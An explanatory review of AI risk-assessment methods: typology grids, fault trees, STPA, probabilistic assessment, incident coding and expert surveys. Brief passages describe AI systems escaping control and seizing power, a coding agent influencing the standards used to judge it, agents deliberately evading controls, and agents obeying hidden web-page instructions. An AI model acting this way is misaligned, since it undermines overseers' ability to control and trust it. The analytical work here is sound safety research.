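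A typology can include an "other" leaf to make it exhaustive, but readers may still underestimate the risks it doesn't name. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that when a tree omits some branches, people don't transfer all of the missing probability to "all other".

### Combining dimensions in a grid

A grid records the answer to every question. The general method is called morphological analysis. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002) traces it to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who developed it to study all the relationships in problems that have many dimensions and are hard to quantify. Analysts have since used it to study policy questions and build scenarios.

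The analyst chooses several dimensions, such as who acts and whether they intend harm, and lists the possible values of each. Each combination of one value from every dimension is a cell in the grid. The analyst then removes the impossible cells and writes a concrete story for each of the others, because a combination that sounds odd in the abstract may describe a plausible disaster.

Analysts can narrow down a large grid more easily by looking for pairs of values that can't occur together and striking out every cell that contains such a pair. A grid with ten dimensions and four values for each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, but only 720 pairs to check. Analysts need to be strict about what counts as impossible. Someone who has never heard of malware escaping its author's control might strike out "intended harm, unwanted outcome" as a contradiction, and so miss a kind of risk that the grid could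 have revealed.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and separately traces the steps from hazard to harm. The next table lists the dimensions and Chin's coding of cyber offence. The last column applies the same definitions to the malware.

| Dimension | Possible values | Cyber offence | Malware that reaches hospitals |
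|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional | Intentional at the company, unintentional at the hospitals |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Variable | Humans |
| Polarity | A single agent or several interacting agents | Single | Single |
| Linearity | Linear path, or a non-linear one with feedback or cascades | Linear | Non-linear if failures cascade |
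| Reach | Mainly those directly involved, or third parties | Directly involved | Third parties |
| Order | First-order effect, or a further consequence of one | First-order | Arguably second-order |

Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, so a full grid would have 2⁶ × 3 = 192 cells. Chin codes only six risks, all already widely discussed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The two that Chin codes as intentional are both linear and affect mainly those directly involved. A deliberate attack that cascades to outsiders therefore has a cell in the grid but isn't among the six risks.

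Chin says that the six risks are not exhaustive and that real risks can combine. The dimensions are still useful for choosing defences, because Chin lists measures for each value. These include checks on customers' identities for intentional harm and methods that examine a whole system for non-linear harm. The malware's harm is both intentional and non-linear, so a developer who codes it on every dimension would consider both kinds of measure.

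An earlier grid, in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was meant to find new risks. It covers only catastrophes that end civilisation or cause human extinction. It crosses eight levels of AI power, from today's narrow systems to an AI that spreads through the galaxy, with ten kinds of agency, including human error, human terror, an AI system's own goals and interaction among many agents. Turchin and Denkenberger report finding several new or neglected scenarios, such as bioterrorists using narrow AI, and a powerful AI that stops working after people have come to depend on it.

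Only about a third of the 80 cells contain an example, but an empty cell doesn't mean the combination is impossible. For instance, the cell for human terror with human-level AI is empty, although terrorists could presumably use such a system. The table would be more useful for finding gaps if it marked which cells Turchin and Denkenberger ruled out and which they left unexplored.

Their text includes a case much like the malware, in which someone builds an AI virus as a weapon against an enemy's infrastructure and it later strikes the whole world, "perhaps by accident". The grid has separate columns for terror and error, so the virus doesn't fit in just one. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that accidents usually have several causes, but they argue that most have one main contributor and that most prevention should focus on it.

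Their example shows how hard it can be to choose that contributor. They use the 2018 Uber crash to illustrate human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but later they say the main remedy is better pedestrian recognition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the same crash to disabled brakes and commercial pressure. The crash would go in a different column in each account.

### An eight-cell example

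A small grid can show which combinations fall under none of the usual headings. This one uses three questions: whether anyone intended harm, whether the outcome matched what the actor wanted, and whether there was one actor or many. An actor is a person or organisation that directs an AI system, and "many" means the actors don't coordinate. If nobody intended harm, the outcome can still match what the actor wanted, because a system may do exactly what its owner hoped and cause harm as a side effect.

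| Harm intended? | Outcome as wanted? | Actors | Example | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One | An attacker uses malware to shut down hospitals | Misuse |
| Yes | Yes | Many | Extremists who have never met attack the same power grid, and it fails as they all hoped | Misuse |
| Yes | No | One | Malware meant for one company shuts down hospitals | No clear heading |
| Yes | No | Many | Two states' automated cyberweapons retaliate against each other until the damage exceeds what either state wanted | No clear heading |
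| No | Yes | One | A company's system raises profits as planned and harms its users | No clear heading |
| No | Yes | Many | Many firms automate profitably, and together they put very many people out of work | Structural risk |
| No | No | One | A system that runs a power grid overloads a faulty line | Accident |
| No | No | Many | Trading algorithms interact and crash the market | Structural risk |

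Misuse, accident and structural risk describe five of the eight cells fairly well. They mainly miss the two cells that combine intended harm with an unwanted outcome. People usually classify such cases as misuse, which hides the loss of control. When two states are involved, even a complete account of each side's intentions wouldn't explain the result, because the escalation depends on how their systems respond to each other.

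A profitable system that harms its users is a less obvious case. *TASRA* includes a story about a company whose automated tests show that it can gain users by making people create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the system is too opaque for an audit to find conclusive evidence, and the company continues. This is an accident in the broad sense, but nothing malfunctioned, so a search for system failures would miss it. Critch and Russell's "wilful indifference" describes it better.

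Even when a cell has a heading, people can disagree about which risks belong in it. In the extremists' case, stopping one attacker might barely reduce the damage, so the attack could count both as misuse and, under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, as a structural risk.

The question about outcomes is also too coarse. "No" covers both an attack that spreads too far and one that fails completely, which are very different risks. Splitting "no" into "less harm than wanted" and "more harm, or harm to someone else" would separate them when a person intended harm, and would increase the grid from eight cells to twelve.

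### Missing dimensions

Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells in a grid. Chin's seven dimensions give 192 cells. Adding Yampolskiy's distinction between before and after deployment, Turchin and Denkenberger's eight levels of AI power, and Critch and Russell's distinction between state and non-state actors would give 192 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 6,144. Writing a story for every cell, at ten minutes each, would take an analyst more than 1,000 hours, although striking out impossible pairs would reduce this. The analyst will probably skip many cells, and may skip the unfamiliar ones, which were the reason for building the grid.

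A more serious limitation is that a grid can only combine dimensions somebody has already chosen. The eight-cell grid has no dimension for whether an AI system pursues its own goal. If a single developer's system escapes the developer's control and seizes power, the case goes in the same cell as the overloaded power line, because both involve one actor, no intent to harm, and an unwanted outcome. Every case still fits in a cell, so the grid gives no sign that it has merged two very different dangers. Chin acknowledges that the seven dimensions may omit useful ones.

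An analyst can find a missing dimension by looking for two cases that share a cell but need different defences. Better maintenance records would help prevent the overloaded line but wouldn't stop an AI system from seizing power, so the analyst should add a dimension that separates the two cases. This test requires the analyst to know both cases already, and the grid can't supply a case that depends on a dimension nobody has thought of.

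## Tracing how a system could cause harm: hazard analysis

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation usually start with a particular system and the losses they want to prevent, such as a melted reactor core or an aircraft leaving the runway. They then trace how the system could produce those losses, a process called hazard analysis. A list of risk types would be of little use because a category like "equipment failure" is too broad to identify which valve matters, and a serious accident may combine a faulty valve with a misleading instrument and a mistaken decision.

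Starting from the system also avoids a problem with grids, which require analysts to decide in advance which kinds of risk exist. Analysts still have to decide what counts as a loss and where the system ends, and those decisions can also leave gaps.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow ties

Fault trees and event trees are two of the standard diagrams in hazard analysis. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event. Causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate, and causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate. An event tree works forward from a first event, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system works. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. An engineer's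 tree describes one specific plant, unlike Critch and Russell's tree, which covers all AI disasters.

Analysts can attach probabilities to the branches. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records only if malware reaches its main server and its backup also fails. With invented yearly probabilities of 10% and 5%, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. This assumes that the two events are independent. If the malware can spread to the backup, the chance that the backup fails once the server is infected might be 50%. The same tree then gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one in 20, which is ten times higher.

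Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking for such correlations quickly becomes laborious, because a risk model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45.

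Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and selected ten. They left out plain fault trees and event trees because they considered them too simple for catastrophic AI risk, which both reduce to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains.

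Bow tie analysis, which they did select, joins the two diagrams and adds safeguards. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and controls along the paths on both sides. For the malware that was meant for one company, the central event could be "malware leaves the company's network". Closing an unnecessary connection to a supplier is a control on the left, and a hospital's offline backups are a control on the right. The backups help whether the malware escaped by accident or somebody sent it to the hospital. The diagram is easy to draw, but it leaves out interactions between causes, so an analyst using it could repeat the mistake about the backup.

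Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend typologies too, because they help people notice blind spots, but they warn that any single typology will probably miss important risks. They advise companies to keep at least two complementary ones and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. They also suggest developing typologies for risks where accident and misuse intersect, but they don't say what the categories would be.

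### STPA step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues developed it for complex systems, especially those with a lot of software, in which a loss can occur even though no part has broken. In Koessler and Schuett's example, an aircraft's wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which can give two brake controllers the same false information about what the wheels are doing. A search for broken parts could easily miss this error.

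Here is how the method might work for an invented company that supplies scheduling software to hospitals. The company gives an AI agent access to its network so that the agent can install updates. A human operator tells the agent what to install and on which computers.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. They might list two: the company can't operate, or patients come to harm because a hospital can't treat them. If they listed only the first, nothing later in the analysis would lead them to consider the hospitals.

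They then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. One hazard is that a hospital's computers are running software the hospital hasn't approved. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not install anything on a hospital's computers without the hospital's approval.

The third step is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what feedback they receive. The company's security team sets the agent's permissions and can stop it, the operator gives it tasks, and the agent sends commands to the computers. Logs and alerts go the other way as feedback. Every controller, whether human or machine, relies on a "process model", its picture of what it controls, which may be wrong or out of date.

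The analysts now take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The security team doesn't stop the agent while it is changing hospital computers |
| Somebody takes it in a context that makes it dangerous | The agent installs software on hospital computers without the hospital's approval |
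| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent installs an update before the company has finished testing it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent stops halfway through an update, and the hospital's computers can no longer exchange data |

The last step is to write loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might occur. In the first scenario for the second row, the operator makes an honest mistake. She wants to update only the company's own computers and selects a group called "all", not knowing that a colleague added the hospitals' computers to it last month. The agent follows her instruction, the update conflicts with the hospitals' other software, and their scheduling systems stop working.

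In a second scenario, an intruder who wants to damage the company steals the operator's password and tells the agent to install malware on the same group. He too believes that the group contains only the company's computers. The agent installs the malware at the hospitals, and their scheduling systems stop working.

A typology would probably put the first scenario under accidents and the second under misuse. In STPA, they are two explanations of one unsafe control action, and both involve the same false belief. The analysts can find that action by asking whether the agent can change a hospital's computers without the hospital's approval, so they don't need to know anyone's intentions.

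Intent still matters when the company chooses its defences. A technical block on unapproved changes to hospital computers would prevent both scenarios, while stronger login checks would help only against the intruder. A screen that lists the affected hospitals would probably alert the operator to her mistake. It might also make this intruder stop, since he has no wish to harm patients, but an intruder who did want to harm them would find the list useful.

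### Analysing safety and security together

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. The steps are nearly the same, but the analysts also ask how an adversary could cause or exploit each unsafe control action. STPA-Sec begins with the losses, rather than with known attackers and weaknesses as security specialists often do, so the analysts will consider the hospitals even if they can't think of anyone who would want to attack them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also write that STPA applies equally well to security losses.

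A joint analysis can also find cases in which one protection disables another. Suppose the company's network locks every administrator's account after a suspicious login. This may keep the intruder out, but if the lock takes effect during the operator's mistaken update, the security team cannot stop the agent. Security reviewers would count the lock as a safeguard, and safety reviewers might assume that the stop command always works, so neither group would have a reason to check the two together.

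This is a good argument for joint analysis, but it doesn't show how much joint analysis adds. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same system to separate safety and security teams and to a combined team, then compare the hazards each found. Even the advantage of ordinary STPA over other techniques is disputed. Koessler and Schuett report its inventors' claim that it has found more causes, but also the view that it may find different causes rather than more. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, they recommend that companies start with bow ties and use STPA for more complex issues.

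An incomplete analysis is also more dangerous when there is an attacker, who will look for a way in that the company hasn't blocked. The analysts' omissions are good places to find one. The operator, by contrast, is no more likely to make a particular mistake because the analysts overlooked it.

### Applications to frontier AI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) may have applied these methods most fully so far, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analysed an AI coding agent working inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong.

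Their STPA lists six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. An unsafe control action that can lead to this hazard is ordering the agent to stop only after it has done harm. The order can come too late without anything breaking, either because the safety team made the right decision but took too long to approve it, or because the warning reached them late.

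Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to examine published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents, and identified about 50 items concerning completeness and consistency. For example, the public documents describe some duties without specifying who carries them out, and they name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can restrict it. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders can't verify that from the public documents.

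A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. It produced four patterns. In one, staff are all under the same pressure to work faster, so they make small, sensible changes to permissions, monitoring and review, and every safeguard loosens at the same time. In another, the company installs a new model before adjusting the safeguards it designed for the old one. The other two concern the agent's influence on the standards and explanations that people use to judge its work. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other candidates, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

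They argue that tests of the model alone would not reveal any of these problems. That is convincing, since the problems lie in the organisation around the model, but it doesn't show that existing typologies lack them. Hendrycks and colleagues' "organisational risks" could include all four patterns. The analysis adds a mechanism, which is that several apparently separate safeguards can weaken for the same reason. A manager would not necessarily realise this from reading the heading "organisational risks".

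The results are candidates for further investigation. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to check whether the patterns occur in practice. They used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and they acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably have identified different hazards. They also drew the system's boundary around the company and defined losses from the company's point of view. They mention links to harm in wider society, but an analysis with that boundary isn't designed to trace harm outside the company, such as malware reaching a hospital.

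Barrett and colleagues took a more general approach and wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes of harm in each part of a control loop, such as the controller, its process model and its sensors. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their work covers one simple control structure and leaves for later systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The MIT repository shows that typologies rarely cover risks from interacting AI systems, so hazard analysis would be especially useful for these systems, but its methods need more work.

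### Probabilities and pathways

Probabilistic risk assessment lays out possible sequences of events and estimates how likely and severe they are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems. Engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and ask assessors to record their assumptions. They prefer wide coverage to precision, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question".

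To find hazards, assessors look at four aspects of an AI system:

- **Capabilities:** the tasks it can perform.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** the inputs, settings and surroundings that allow it to act.
- **Impact domains:** the parts of society or nature in which harm would occur.

They imagine each aspect in turn rising to its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. For the company's update agent, they might imagine that it gains access to every customer's network but no new skills. They then consider how the aspects interact.

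Assessors also ask whether harm would come from the system's competence, its incompetence or both. The malware that reached the hospitals would involve both if the model could write code that copies itself but could not predict where the code would go. Wisakanto and colleagues expect such combinations because AI systems can be very good at planning and still have serious blind spots. Chin's grid has no separate category for these combinations because it allows only success at something unwanted or failure at something wanted.

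Chin also modelled the path to each of six catastrophic risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin generally uses "hazard" for a capability of the model, whereas in STPA it means a dangerous state of the whole system. The numbers of hazards in two analyses are therefore comparable only if both use the word in the same sense.

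What analysts find can depend on the direction in which they trace a path. If they start with a model that can write malware and follow the attacker's plan, they may stop once the attacker has damaged the company, because that completes the plan. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing paths backward from the harm as well. An analyst who starts from a hospital that can't treat patients would ask what could disable its computers, and would probably find the supplier's connection without having to imagine who might use it or why.

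Stopping too early can badly distort an estimate. In one approach that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts estimate how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and that each success costs the company $2 million:

10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $1 million a year

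Now suppose that one successful attack in 20 also spreads to hospitals and causes $200 million of harm there:

10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × $200 million = $5 million a year

The full estimate is $6 million, so an analysis that stops at the attacker's goal would leave out five-sixths of the expected harm, and better figures for the first calculation would not correct the omission.

### Completeness uncertainty

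Nuclear engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about what an assessment leaves out, as distinct from uncertainty about its numbers or its model. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how such omissions can matter. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and the reactor began losing cooling water. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

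Safety assessments for reactor licences had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. A presidential commission under John Kemeny later criticised this emphasis, because smaller leaks are more likely and can also destroy a core. The danger was known but underrated. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks as an important source of risk, though for a reactor of a different make, and in 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they stopped the leak in time.

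In STPA terms, the operators at Three Mile Island took an unsafe control action because poor feedback had given them a false process model. This analysis is made in hindsight, so it doesn't prove that an STPA would have found the sequence beforehand. But it suggests that looking only for broken parts would have been inadequate, because the stuck valve alone might not have destroyed the core.

Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to argue that many current AI risk models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help a developer compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. No objective test can show whether a set of scenarios is large enough, either. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and recommend leaving a generous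 margin for unforeseen risks.

Much of the older practice carries over to AI. Developers can define losses, trace feedback and check whether safeguards share a weakness without fully understanding how a model works inside. Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation. The method that looks at everyday variation needed more adaptation because it relies on technology behaving consistently, which AI agents often don't do. It also relies on everyone trying to do the job well, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its controls. Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to be more useful for keeping AI systems under control than for giving them the right goals.

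Analysts can place less confidence in risk estimates for AI than in those for some older industries. They can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and that records of near misses are poor. In a broader survey, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) conclude that many methods for assessing AI risk remain theoretical or specific to one field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation.

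AI systems also change faster than reactors. If a company replaces its agent's model or gives the agent access to another network, the control structure its analysts drew may no longer match the system, and they would then need to repeat at least part of the analysis.

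## Testing categories against incidents, experts and open-ended trials

Grids and hazard analyses depend on what their authors can imagine. Analysts can also test a finished typology against material its authors didn't choose, such as past incidents, the judgement of outside experts, or the results of trials in which people or language models look for harm without a list to guide them.

### Coding real incidents

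In an incident test, coders read reports of real cases and assign each one to a category. They count the cases that fit only under "other" and those that seem to belong in two categories. Two or more coders also independently code some of the same cases to measure how often they agree. Many cases under "other" may indicate a missing category, and frequent disagreement suggests that two categories overlap or are vaguely defined.

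The plain percentage of matching choices makes agreement look better than it is, because coders sometimes match by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders sort 100 incidents into misuse and accidents, that each puts 70 under misuse, and that they agree on 80. Coders who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

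(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. On a random sample of 150, agreement between coders (alpha) was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Coders found the distinction between improper and malicious use among the hardest to make. It depends on what the user wanted, and a news story may describe what he did without establishing why. Few of these incidents come close to a catastrophe, but the malware that reached the hospitals is hard to classify for the same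 reason.

Coders can also agree on a label that leaves out part of an incident. Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm. Under a rule like that, every coder might put the malware under malicious use, and the data would contain no record of its unplanned spread.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded every failure that contributed to an incident. When someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, they coded both the system's false output and the user's failure to check it, because the harm required both.

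When coders may choose several labels, researchers can still measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number that either used. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who labelled five AI security incidents averaged 0.71, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. Five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap is a reason for caution about studies in which language models do most of the coding.

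### How two incident databases classify cases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them in March 2026. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the database hosts several typologies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of these typologies to the whole database, so the share of its incidents that would fit no category is unknown.

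Two of these typologies have a fairly long history. The typology from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorts harms, separating tangible ones, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Goals, Methods, and Failures records what a system was for, which techniques it used and what went wrong technically. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from the first typology and 188 from the second.

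In the second typology, coders can mark a label as "known" or only "potential". *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports that just over half of the labels on the first 41 incidents were "potential". Incidents had nearly four technical causes each on average, so a typology that allowed only one per incident would have left out most of them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases automatically from news reports. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the monitor's records describe the harm, the economic context, the data, the model, the task and any response. These headings closely follow the OECD's general framework for AI systems, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and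 colleagues, 2026) summarises. Neither description includes a heading for intent, so the headings alone probably wouldn't separate an attack from a malfunction.

The two databases also define incidents differently. Suppose the malware damages the company, but somebody cuts the supplier's connection before the malware reaches a hospital. The danger to the hospitals fits the AI Incident Database's definition, which covers near harm. The OECD would call it a "hazard", because it reserves "incident" for harm that has occurred. A count that excludes hazards would therefore miss some of the best warnings of larger disasters.

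Some newer datasets make mixed cases even harder to find. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from the news, gives each incident one of eight causal tags, which record whether the cause was human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. In the MIT repository, coders could put the malware's mixed intent under "Other", but in *RiskNet* they would have to choose between intentional and unintentional. They could still record the malware as both a cyberattack and a safety failure, because *RiskNet* allows several tags for the subject of the risk.

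### Misfits that changed a typology

Li and colleagues began with categories from earlier typologies and revised them as they coded 499 incidents involving generative AI. They found one harm that fit none of the existing categories, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines closed their online submission portals after a flood of low-quality AI-generated work.

They made a larger change to the list of causes. Their starting list covered engineering failures and had no proper place for the many incidents that came from the way people used a system. They added categories for these, and use-related failures were the largest group, with 301 occurrences, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and nine for release.

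Jiao and colleagues found that headings in general typologies, such as psychological harm, were too broad to distinguish dependence on a chatbot from other kinds of distress. They added more specific types, including compulsive use, over-reliance and sexualisation.

Popchanovska and colleagues used incidents to test a typology of mitigations, rather than of risks. The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. A language model extracted the responses described in 9,705 news articles, found some in about 6,900, and proposed groups for them. The researchers compared these groups with the existing typology by hand and added four categories:

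- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a product
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The nine new subcategories received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels (40%), so a typology compiled from published advice had missed much of what people do after an incident. The exact share is uncertain because the language model also assigned the labels, although the researchers checked samples. Deriving categories from events can also produce categories for common responses that may not reduce harm, such as "Avoidance and denial", which covers companies that reject responsibility.

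A large "other" group doesn't always mean that a typology is missing categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested a list of security risks published by OWASP, a community of software security specialists. Language models sorted 6,639 public reports into 20 candidate categories and marked 2,394 of them as out of scope. Many of these concerned biased hiring tools or facial recognition, which the list never aimed to cover. The collection included them because one of its sources records all kinds of AI harm and the others were searched with general AI keywords.

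Coders may also leave a case unclassified because they know too little about it. Jiao and colleagues could not assign 112 of their incidents to any category of harm to an individual child, because the reports lacked detail. Somebody has to read the unclassified cases before adding a category, to separate those that fit no existing category from those that are irrelevant or have too little detail.

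Finding no cases outside the list can also be misleading. Lambros and Wilson compared classifiers on 1,200 reports that a person had checked, about 38% of which belonged outside the list. Their baseline classifier never chose "out of scope", so it forced hundreds of reports into categories that didn't fit, and its output alone would have made the list look exhaustive.

They also found cases that fit several categories. A deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI, or as an attack through images and sound. Human reviewers also struggled with this overlap, so a better classifier wouldn't remove it.

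### What incident records leave out

An AI catastrophe that hasn't happened can't appear in an incident database, and its absence is weak evidence that it is unlikely. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10% every year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten years without one would therefore be unsurprising even if the danger were very high, and the danger may well change as AI systems improve.

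Incidents can still warn of catastrophes that have smaller versions. Malware that shut down three hospitals would leave a record. If someone classifying the incident noticed that the attacker hadn't meant to reach the hospitals, they could ask what would happen if malware reached 300. An AI system seizing power may have no smaller version, or none that anyone would recognise. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no equivalent system in wide use.

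Slow harms are also hard to record. Li and colleagues note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to date the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the damage to families lasted long after the accusations. The editors could record one scandal or a separate incident for every family, which changes any count of incidents.

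Journalists also favour sensational events, such as deepfakes, over failures that companies discover in private. Even when a case becomes public, the information needed to explain it is often missing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, details of the tools an agent used and, where possible, its written reasoning. Without these, someone classifying the incident may not be able to tell whether an agent attacked a hospital because a user ordered it to, because it followed hidden instructions on a web page, or because it misunderstood its task.

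### Asking experts

Experts can judge risks that have no recorded incidents. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method. In this method, participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, but estimated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

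Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in each of 24 AI risk subdomains between late 2025 and late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 subdomains if organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, it was still above 10% for five subdomains and at least 5% for all 24.

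These figures are very high, partly because the threshold is lower than some others. A loss of $100 billion qualifies even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief, which may not match how often such events would occur. The figures are hard to check against past experience, because a 10% chance over five years is only about 2% a year.

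The estimates can't be added up either, because the subdomains overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, and received an estimated 21.0% chance of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, and received 21.5%. An expert could reasonably consider the hospital malware under either heading. The results don't show how much of the second figure comes from deliberate attacks with unintended consequences.

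The survey can show that people neglect a listed risk, but it can't reveal which risks the list lacks. An expert worried about an unlisted risk could mention it in a comment or raise the rating of the nearest subdomain, but that risk would have no estimate of its own. Even the question about the experts' three greatest concerns offered only the same 24 choices. Surveying more experts would have made the averages steadier, but the missing risks would still have had no estimates.

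A typology can list a risk while the scale used to rate its severity has no place for the harm involved, as happened with AI welfare. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas in which experts had to rate severity, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covers harm to AI systems. Experts were instructed to adapt the column for human and civil rights instead. Several found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main figures.

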